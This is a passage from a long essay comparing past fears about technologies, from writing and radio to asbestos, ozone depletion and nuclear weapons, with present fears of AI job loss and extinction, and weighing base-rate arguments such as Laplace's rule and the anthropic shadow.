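Atkinson charged that alarm about AI would weaken support for it, whatever the alarmists intended. As a forecast about investment, this was wrong: investors put large sums into AI over the following decade, and fear of the technology helped motivate people to start companies that build it. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to develop AI safely, and Anthropic had similar origins.

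It has done better as a forecast about public opposition. The November lawsuit is the clearest case, because the plaintiffs cite AI company leaders' warnings as part of their argument for stopping those companies. But much of the resistance to AI has causes other than warnings of extinction. People who oppose data centres near their homes usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land. They resemble the original Luddites more than Yudkowsky does, because they object to a particular harm that other people's machines do to them.

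The most serious form of the accusation concerns violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) discusses an April 2026 attack in which a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had earlier told podcast makers that AI would probably end the human race, and had a list of AI leaders to kill. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who believe the end is near become more willing to accept extreme acts. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see violence as a way to stop AI from threatening humanity.

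These cases show that fear of extinction can be part of a violent person's reasons, but not how often it leads to violence or whether these people would have found another cause. Most people who hold the doomsday threat theory want laws and treaties, and an attack on one executive would not stop development at that company, let alone at its rivals. Abrams asks company leaders to describe the risks soberly, not to hide them. That is good advice, but even a sober statement that AI might kill everyone would be frightening.

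People who attack doomers as Luddites can also use apocalyptic language. Abrams notes that the investor Peter Thiel gave lectures in 2025 warning of a "luddite antichrist" and a possible Armageddon. If talk of the end times encourages violence, it could do so whichever side it comes from.

Even where warnings do increase opposition, that doesn't make them wrong. A geologist who warns that a dam is unsafe makes people less willing to live below it, which harms them if the dam is sound but may save their lives if it is about to fail. Atkinson's accusation therefore depends on a separate argument that the danger is small or distant. Russell and Tegmark complained that ITIF offered little more than the assertion that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off". That view was common in 2015, but progress in 2026 has made it much harder to defend.

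### Are they repeating an old mistake?

The charge can also mean that people who fear AI are repeating the Luddites' error. This assumes that the Luddites were wrong, but the weavers were right about their own lives. The lesson for workers is that a technology can make a country richer while it ruins a large trade for decades. Atkinson's promise that faster AI development would raise wages assumes a link between technological progress and higher wages that Ricardo stopped taking for granted in 1821.

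The later recovery also offers only limited reassurance about AI. Wages rose after 1840 partly because new industries needed people for new tasks and because workers gained political power. Both conditions could fail in the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an 1821 letter in which Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour. Restrepo's wage ceiling stays above zero, which suggests that Ricardo slightly overstated the point, but his scenario is still closer to what people fear from advanced AI than to what happened in Lancashire.

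Acemoglu and Johnson do not think that outcome is inevitable. They argue that companies and governments can choose to develop AI that gives workers better information and new tasks, instead of using it mainly to replace and monitor them. This view is hopeful, but unlike ITIF's optimism, it depends on people steering the technology as well as speeding it up.

The fear that AI will cause human extinction has little in common with the Luddites' fears. They expected certain machines to make certain workers poorer, and those workers' grandchildren lived to enjoy higher wages. If AI killed everyone, there would be no later generation to recover. Someone could therefore believe that the Luddites were entirely wrong about looms and still think that Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence. A technological optimist who argues that fears about new technology are usually exaggerated needs many more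 cases than one revolt in the textile trade.

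## Fears about earlier technologies and how they turned out

People have worried about new technology for at least 2,400 years. They have feared that it would damage minds and morals, take away work, or injure and kill people, and the outcomes have varied widely. Many cases are harder to judge than popular anecdotes suggest. When a feared disaster doesn't happen, it may have been impossible all along, or somebody may have prevented it.

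### Minds and morals

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian god who offers a king the art of writing as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing "will create forgetfulness in the learners' souls" (quoted in *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*), because people will trust external marks instead of remembering for themselves. He was partly right, since few people today could recite a long epic as some Greek performers did. But writing preserves far more than anyone can remember, including Plato's account of this warning.

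In 1565 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained that the printing press was overwhelming people with information. He had already worked on a huge catalogue of printed books as a remedy, and later readers also had indexes, encyclopaedias and reviews to guide them. Most of the harm print caused came from what people chose to publish, such as pamphlets that inflamed religious wars and a popular manual for hunting witches.

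By the eighteenth century, critics were worrying about novels. They wrote of reading addiction and "reading mania", which they associated with recklessness and immorality (Orben, 2020, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*). Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero shoots himself, for fear that readers would copy him. The evidence for a wave of copycat suicides at the time is anecdotal. Modern researchers have found that suicides tend to rise after one gets prominent news coverage, so the fear had some basis, but novels did not corrupt readers in general.

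Radio spread much faster. Americans owned about 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Those who consumed the most were more nervous and had worse sleep and eating habits. Her comparison could not show that the dramas caused these problems, because anxious children may have been more drawn to them. Concern about radio has since almost disappeared, and Orben writes that many parents today would welcome radio drama if it replaced their children's phones.

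The dispute about violent video games has lasted longer. Some psychologists have linked the games to small increases in aggressive behaviour, such as shouting and pushing, while others doubt even that. Nobody has shown that they cause serious violence, and youth violence in the United States fell sharply from the mid-1990s while gaming spread. But a small minority of players lose control of how much they play, which the World Health Organization recognises as gaming disorder.

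Adults have also feared for their own privacy. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" in which people saw a new technology as a threat and then accepted it, first with portable cameras and later with drones and wearable devices. People got used to cameras, but the law also changed. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded to instant photography and intrusive newspapers by arguing for a legal right to privacy, which courts and legislatures gradually adopted.

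### Orben's cycle

Orben compares researchers who study these fears to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever. Each time a new technology arrives, they start again from the bottom. The cycle has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** People assume that a technology affects everyone in the same way and that society can do little to steer it. They connect it with a trend that already worries them, usually among children.
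2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by defending children against a new industry, but leave scientists to find the answers.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they repeat the questions their predecessors asked about the last one.
4. **No progress and a new panic.** The evidence comes too late to guide policy, and attention moves to something newer.

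Comic books went through the first two stages in the 1950s. Americans were alarmed about juvenile delinquency, and in 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for contributing to it. His work helped bring about restrictions on their content. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television, video games and song lyrics.

At the third stage, researchers tend to ask first whether a technology harms children in general, and only later which children it harms, which content is harmful, and whether troubled children simply use it more. Researchers had reached these better questions about film by 1933 and radio by 1941, but the early studies of smartphones started again with the general question.

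Orben's account implies that a fear can fade without anyone disproving it. People stop worrying about radio when television arrives. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Experience may teach them that it is harmless, or they may just get used to it. So if an old fear sounds funny now, that is only weak evidence that it was wrong.

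The cycle also fits some fears much better than others. Nearly all of Orben's examples are media that children use in their free time, and the supposed effects of these media on character are much harder to measure than boiler explosions or lost jobs.

### Machines and jobs

In 1930, with unemployment rising, John Maynard Keynes published an essay called "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He thought machines were replacing workers faster than the economy could find new work for them, but that this was a temporary problem of adjustment. In the long run, he expected people to become so rich that a 15-hour work week would be enough and their main difficulty would be filling their free time.

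*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) shows that Keynes's forecast about working hours was reasonable. The American manufacturing week had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that rate it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. It stayed far above that. Hours did fall over a longer period, from about 2,950 a year for the average worker in the rich Western economies in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Keynes was right that people would become much richer, but they used more of their gains to buy things, and less to cut their hours, than he expected.

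Other economists were gloomier. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later headed the US government's labour statistics, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than employers took them back, and thought age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that the unemployment had little to do with machines. Evidence from the Second World War supported Lonigan's view. American unemployment fell to around 1% once the government was buying enough goods, even though the machines were still there and had improved.

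The fear returned with factory automation and the first business computers. US unemployment reached 7% in 1961. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution", which warned that automated production would need less and less human labour and called for a government-guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission on automation reported in 1966 that weak demand was a more important cause of unemployment than machines, and that technology eliminated particular jobs but not the need for work. By then unemployment was below 4%. The commission still took the problem of displaced workers seriously, and recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find work.

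Computers brought another round of predictions. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's forecast that within thirty years, as little as 2% of the world's existing workforce would be enough to produce everything people wanted. By 2025 the forecast was nowhere near correct.

Mokyr and colleagues find that predictions of mass technological unemployment have been mostly wrong since the Industrial Revolution, and give two main reasons. Earlier machines could do only a limited range of tasks, so they increased the demand for people who did the rest, such as mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created products and industries that nobody had foreseen, so a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

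Cash machines illustrate the first reason. People feared that the machines would put bank tellers out of work. The machines did let banks run a branch with fewer tellers, but this made branches cheaper, so American banks opened more of them. The number of tellers did not fall substantially until decades later, when online and phone banking caused the job losses that people had feared.

The averages also hide many people's losses, such as those of the handloom weavers. More recently, as Mokyr and colleagues point out, computers have replaced routine work in offices and factories more easily than work that requires constant adjustment to new situations. Many people who lost middling jobs then had to compete for lower-paid ones. The extra leisure also went to different people than Keynes imagined. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure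 a week and university graduates gained less than one, though some of this leisure was due to a lack of work.

### AI and employment so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. But the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low even when few employers are hiring, because the workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed.

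Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may appear in hiring before they appear in unemployment. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" job market that Goldman Sachs expects to last another year. The bank thinks the layoffs are delayed, but this forecast has not yet been confirmed.

The clearest signs of harm concern young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

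Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and dismissals contributed little. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helped workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the occupations had begun to diverge before generative AI was available.

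Two other American studies seem at first to conflict. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower.

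Both findings can be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates as a whole, while the Census Bureau study focused on the most exposed fields of study. Part of the fall in earnings also came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries. A programmer who takes a job in a shop earns less but is still employed, so the unemployment rate does not rise.

The pattern in France is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that companies that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as other companies.

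The effects also appear to be spreading. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, describes an analysis in which productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most rose from 2.2% to 5.0% a year after 2022. Wilkins cautions that productivity can rise because companies employ fewer people, without producing much more. On the evidence up to December 2026, the fear that AI would end work has not come true, but AI has probably made it harder for some people to start a career, as was also feared.

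### Railways, genes and the year 2000

Early critics of railways warned that passengers might suffocate in tunnels or that high speed would damage their bodies and minds. Some of the most famous quotations are probably later inventions, but people did have these fears. The fears were unfounded, and passengers travelled at 30 miles an hour without harm.

At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, a locomotive ran over the politician William Huskisson, who died that evening. Britain set up a railway inspectorate in 1840, but it had little power to make companies adopt safer equipment. In 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew divided it, and the rear carriages, which lacked automatic brakes, rolled back into the next train, killing about 80 people. Within three months Parliament required automatic brakes on passenger trains and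 signalling that kept trains apart. Railways became safe because engineers and governments learned from disasters that killed dozens of people at a time.

Molecular biologists tried to act before any disaster happened. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different species, and the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest work.

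In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued similar rules in 1976.

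No epidemic followed. The precautions may have worked, but later tests suggest that most of the experiments had posed little danger. In one test, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. The government relaxed the rules as such evidence accumulated, and by 1982 patients were using human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The fear was mostly unfounded, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974, and the halt did them little harm.

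The Year 2000 problem is harder to classify. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. A bank's program could then calculate a century of negative interest. People feared that power stations, aircraft and payment systems would fail together at midnight. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion finding and correcting the faults, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

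Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few serious failures. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that American companies had already repaired. The fault was real. In Sheffield, a laboratory computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented many errors of this kind, but the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated.

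### The ozone layer

The destruction of the ozone layer is the best example of a disaster that people averted. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to this layer, where sunlight would split off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

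Manufacturers called the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer speculative, but the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays by the end of the 1970s. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first limited the production of CFCs and then phased it out. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, which made agreement much easier.

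We can be confident that action on CFCs mattered because scientists measured the damage, identified the chemistry behind it and then saw chlorine levels fall as production stopped. CHE (2013), slides from a meeting of the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, cite a United Nations estimate that the action avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts from 1987. Those totals come from models of a world without the treaty, so they are much less certain than the fall in chlorine.

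### Nuclear weapons

Many people expected the invention of nuclear weapons to lead to nuclear war. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons during the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Deterrence, treaties and a direct line between Washington and Moscow probably all helped.

Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but another officer might not have. Eight decades without nuclear war show that it was not inevitable, but the risk may still have been high, and the weapons still exist.

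The wartime fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere came from the physicist Edward Teller, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that the physicist Emil Konopinski showed this to be "incredibly impossible". According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin summarised the wartime work in a 1946 paper, known as report LA-602.

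The calculation compares how fast very hot air gains energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy as hot electrons radiate. Most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, so any value above 1 meant that the reaction would die out.

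Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that two nuclei would react whenever they touched with enough energy. Even so, they calculated that energy losses would exceed gains at every temperature, although the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperatures. A bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material completely to heat enough air to such a temperature, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would help stop the reaction. The physicists still recommended more research because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

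Eight years later, American weapon designers badly underestimated a different danger. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, they exploded a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield the equivalent of about 5 or 6 million tonnes of TNT. It yielded 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily, but assumed that the more plentiful lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. When very fast neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced a great deal of tritium too.

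Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, where many people developed burns and radiation sickness. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of its 23 crew members died within seven months. The Bravo designers' calculation failed because they left out an important reaction that they thought didn't matter. In LA-602, the physicists knew which reaction rate they lacked and assumed the worst about it, so their calculation succeeded.

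### Dangers that people feared too little

The Bravo explosion lasted seconds, but other underestimated technologies did damage over decades. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, so builders and shipyards used it as a safety material. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned that its sharp dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry. Doctors had good evidence that asbestos caused lung cancer by 1955 and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, by 1960. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

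About 5,000 people a year in Britain still die from asbestos-related disease. The cancers asbestos causes can take 30 or 40 years to appear, so millions of people had breathed the dust by the time the deaths were obvious. Manufacturers had strong reasons to dispute the evidence, and customers saw a product that protected them from fire.

Warnings about leaded petrol were early and unusually precise. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. In 1924 five workers who were making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public so gradually that nobody would notice until leaded petrol was in almost universal use. A government committee studied garage workers and drivers for a few months,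 found no good reason for a ban and recommended further research. The industry paid for most of that research for decades afterwards.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 report on hazards that people recognised too late, includes a chapter on leaded petrol. Lead damages children's developing brains even at low levels. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the country phased out leaded petrol and removed lead from other products. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

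Midgley also helped invent CFCs to replace refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were safer for people in their kitchens, but nobody had considered what they would do in the stratosphere.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often argue that governments waste money and hold back useful products by acting on false alarms. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of the agency's report. The editors of an earlier volume had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

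Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. Most came from a few publications, which were largely hostile to regulation. Hansen and Tickner then compared each case with recent scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies.

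To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A government must have taken action to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole country against swine flu.
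- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials believed caused cancer in people.
- US regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 were real risks. Acid rain, for instance, had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although two of the books called it harmless. In about another third, the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on, cases in which critics had considered only one of several dangers, and cases in which removing one risk would have created another. Nitrites in cured meat, for example, can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a deadly kind of food poisoning. US regulators responded by lowering the permitted amount and requiring an ingredient similar to vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction.

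The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be a reasonable mistake. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and one died. Previous new strains had always led to major epidemics. The 1957 and 1968 epidemics had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 people, and in 1957 the vaccine had come too late for most people. President Ford set aside $135 million, and 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, but the vaccination campaign caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials gave this little consideration because they thought distributing the stored vaccine would take too long.

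Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that people ignored. Their review is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable. It does not show how often warnings are false, because they examined only health and environmental cases that critics had already picked out, and did not count ignored dangers in the same way.

Their definition also excludes many claims that most people would call false alarms. Many parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over the claim that it causes autism, and large studies found no link, but they do not count this case because no government restricted the vaccine. They also listed brain cancer from mobile phones as unresolved, but a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link in 2024. The four confirmed cases are therefore a minimum.

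### Four outcomes

Some technologies belong in more than one group because people feared several things about them. Recombinant DNA is in the first group because later tests found little danger, even though scientists also took precautions. The placement of nuclear war in the third group is provisional.

| Outcome | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded | Writing, print, novels and radio would ruin minds or morals | No general harm appeared, and people adapted |
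| Unfounded | Automation or computers would end most work | Demand recovered and new kinds of jobs appeared |
| Unfounded | Train speeds would damage passengers' bodies | They did not |
| Unfounded | A nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere | Energy losses made this impossible |
| Unfounded | Engineered bacteria would cause epidemics | Later tests found little danger in most experiments |
| Unfounded | Swine flu would sweep the United States in 1976 | The virus did not spread widely |
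| True for some people | Video games would harm players | A small minority developed gaming disorder |
| True for some people | New machines would take workers' jobs | Some trades lost badly while total employment grew |
| True for some people | AI would take jobs | Hiring of young people fell in exposed occupations, with no mass unemployment by late 2026 |
| Averted by action | Trains would crash | Many people died before better brakes and signals reduced the danger |
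| Averted by action | Computers would fail in 2000 | Repairs prevented many faults, though predictions of collapse were exaggerated |
| Averted by action | CFCs would destroy the ozone layer | Governments phased them out after serious damage had begun |
| Averted by action | Nuclear weapons would lead to nuclear war | None so far, thanks to deterrence, diplomacy and luck |
| Underestimated | Asbestos dust would injure workers | It killed far more people than early regulators expected |
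| Underestimated | Leaded petrol would slowly poison the public | It did so for decades |
| Underestimated | The Castle Bravo test would spread fallout | The explosion was about two and a half times as large as expected |

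## What the record of past fears implies about AI

Technological optimists argue that people who are alarmed about AI are probably mistaken, because earlier technologies also alarmed people and humanity survived them and prospered. For example, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo explained why she does not fear extinction from AI by saying that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

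Guo exaggerates how often past alarms were about extinction. Few were, and critics of the railways, for example, feared for passengers' minds and bodies. But the argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because no technology has yet killed everybody, whatever people feared. It works less well for smaller harms, since asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs did much of the damage that early critics had warned about.

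The argument combines the claims that technologies rarely cause catastrophes and that alarms about them are unreliable. It also relies on the assumption that AI resembles the technologies people feared before.

### The base rate of extinction

No past technology has caused human extinction, so the base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases, is zero. That doesn't show that the next technology carries no risk of extinction, just as five heads in five coin tosses don't show that tails is impossible.

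The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, called the rule of succession. It assumes that every technology has the same unknown chance of causing extinction, and that before we look at the evidence, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n technologies without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is:

1/(n + 2)

With 50 past technologies, the probability is 1/52, or about 2%. The rule in effect adds two imaginary technologies to the record, one that killed everyone and one that did not.

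The clean record of past technologies does not reduce the estimated risk from AI to zero, because such a record is quite likely even when the danger is real. If each technology had a 1% chance of ending humanity, 50 in a row would still prove harmless about 61% of the time. If the chance were 10%, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10% per technology, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1%.

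The 2% figure is still unreliable, partly because of the rule's starting assumption. Before the first technology, when n is zero, the rule gives a 50% chance of extinction, which is implausibly high for a stone axe. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that no technology can cause extinction, and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. After 50 harmless technologies, the chance that any technology can cause extinction is only 1/52, so the estimate for the next one is 1/52 × 1/52, or about 0.04%, which is about fifty times lower than 2% on the same evidence.

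It is also unclear what counts as one technology. Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applies Laplace's rule to a comparison of Bostrom's, in which inventing is like drawing balls from an urn and a black ball is a technology that destroys humanity. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). Harling tried several ways of counting draws:

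| One draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of extinction in the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

Harling doesn't take these numbers literally, but concludes that if far more invention lies ahead than behind, the lack of disasters so far is not very reassuring. This conclusion is reasonable, although a method that can give either 1% or 90% is not much use for estimating a probability.

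Laplace's rule also treats all technologies as equally dangerous. Looms could never have killed everyone, so their safety record is no evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, counted only inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction, and used a starting assumption that gives a lower probability, 1/(2n + 2). The chance of extinction within 50 years of such an invention came out between 0.6%, if there have been about 80 of them, and 6.3%, if there have been about seven. Freitas-Groff expects even these estimates to be too high, because they ignore everything else we know. But if we counted only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, Laplace's rule would give 25%, nearly all of it from the rule's starting assumption.

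### What an alarm adds

Laplace's rule does not account for the alarm many people feel about AI. Whether this alarm should raise the estimate depends on how often people are alarmed about harmless technologies.

If 20 of 1,000 technologies (2%) are dangerous, and people raise the alarm about 95% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the harmless ones, there will be 19 true alarms and 784 false ones. Someone who hears an alarm should then estimate the chance that the technology is dangerous at 19/803, or about 2.4%, barely above the original 2%. If people raised the alarm about only 10% of harmless technologies, there would be 98 false alarms, and the estimate would rise to 19/117, or about 16%.

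These percentages are only illustrative, but they show where the optimists' argument goes too far. If false alarms are very common, an alarm is almost no evidence of danger, so the estimate stays near 2% but does not fall below it. An alarm would lower the estimate only if harmless technologies were more likely than dangerous ones to cause alarm, and nobody has shown that they are.

An alarm with a 2.4% chance of being right is very probably mistaken, but the risk may still be too high to accept. In Jones's second model, for example, the most cautious society would refuse a 2.4% risk of extinction if AI brought 10% growth but did not lengthen lives.

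Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found some evidence about how to tell true alarms from false ones by examining 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, a notice for a talk by Mazur, mentions asbestos, thalidomide, the flavouring MSG and the contraceptive pill among them. With decades of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaigners. They were also true more often when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of media hype made no difference to how often warnings were true.

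The warnings about AI only partly meet these standards. Many come from distinguished scientists, but they rest largely on arguments about future systems and appear alongside a lot of other bad news about AI. Mazur's patterns also have exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who was writing as a journalist rather than a researcher when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*.

A technology's own makers probably seldom raise alarms about it when it is harmless, because they usually have reason to reassure people, as the sellers of leaded petrol and CFCs did. In 2008, when a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider for fear that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the machine was safe. AI researchers have not reached a similar agreement about AI, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers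 of a technology he had helped to create.

But people have also raised false alarms about technologies they were developing. Biologists feared their own recombinant DNA research enough to pause it, and Teller worried while working on the atomic bomb that it might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists later tested or calculated these dangers and found them small. Nobody can yet do this for superintelligence. Warnings from AI companies are weaker evidence than Hinton's, because people who already feared AI founded some of those companies, and the warnings may serve the companies' interests.

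Simply counting the experts who have signed a warning also overstates the evidence, because AI researchers read the same papers and repeat one another's arguments. With the illustrative figures, one maker's warning raises the estimate from 2% to 16%. A second would raise it to 65% if it were fully independent, but it usually adds much less.

### Could the record have looked different?

However dangerous technology is, anyone alive to study its history will find that it has never killed everybody. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate catastrophic risks. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could have survived to observe.

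In their simplest example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. If the survivors took 9% as the chance of an eruption, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

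The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in probabilities based on history. They mainly discuss natural disasters, but if they are right, the same reasoning applies to technology, and the fact that no technology has wiped us out so far is no evidence that none will.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of possible eruptions, and Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill sees that people on Earth have survived for a long time with few eruptions, and reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare there. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows.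 He also knows that he is Jack, but this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should agree with Jill.

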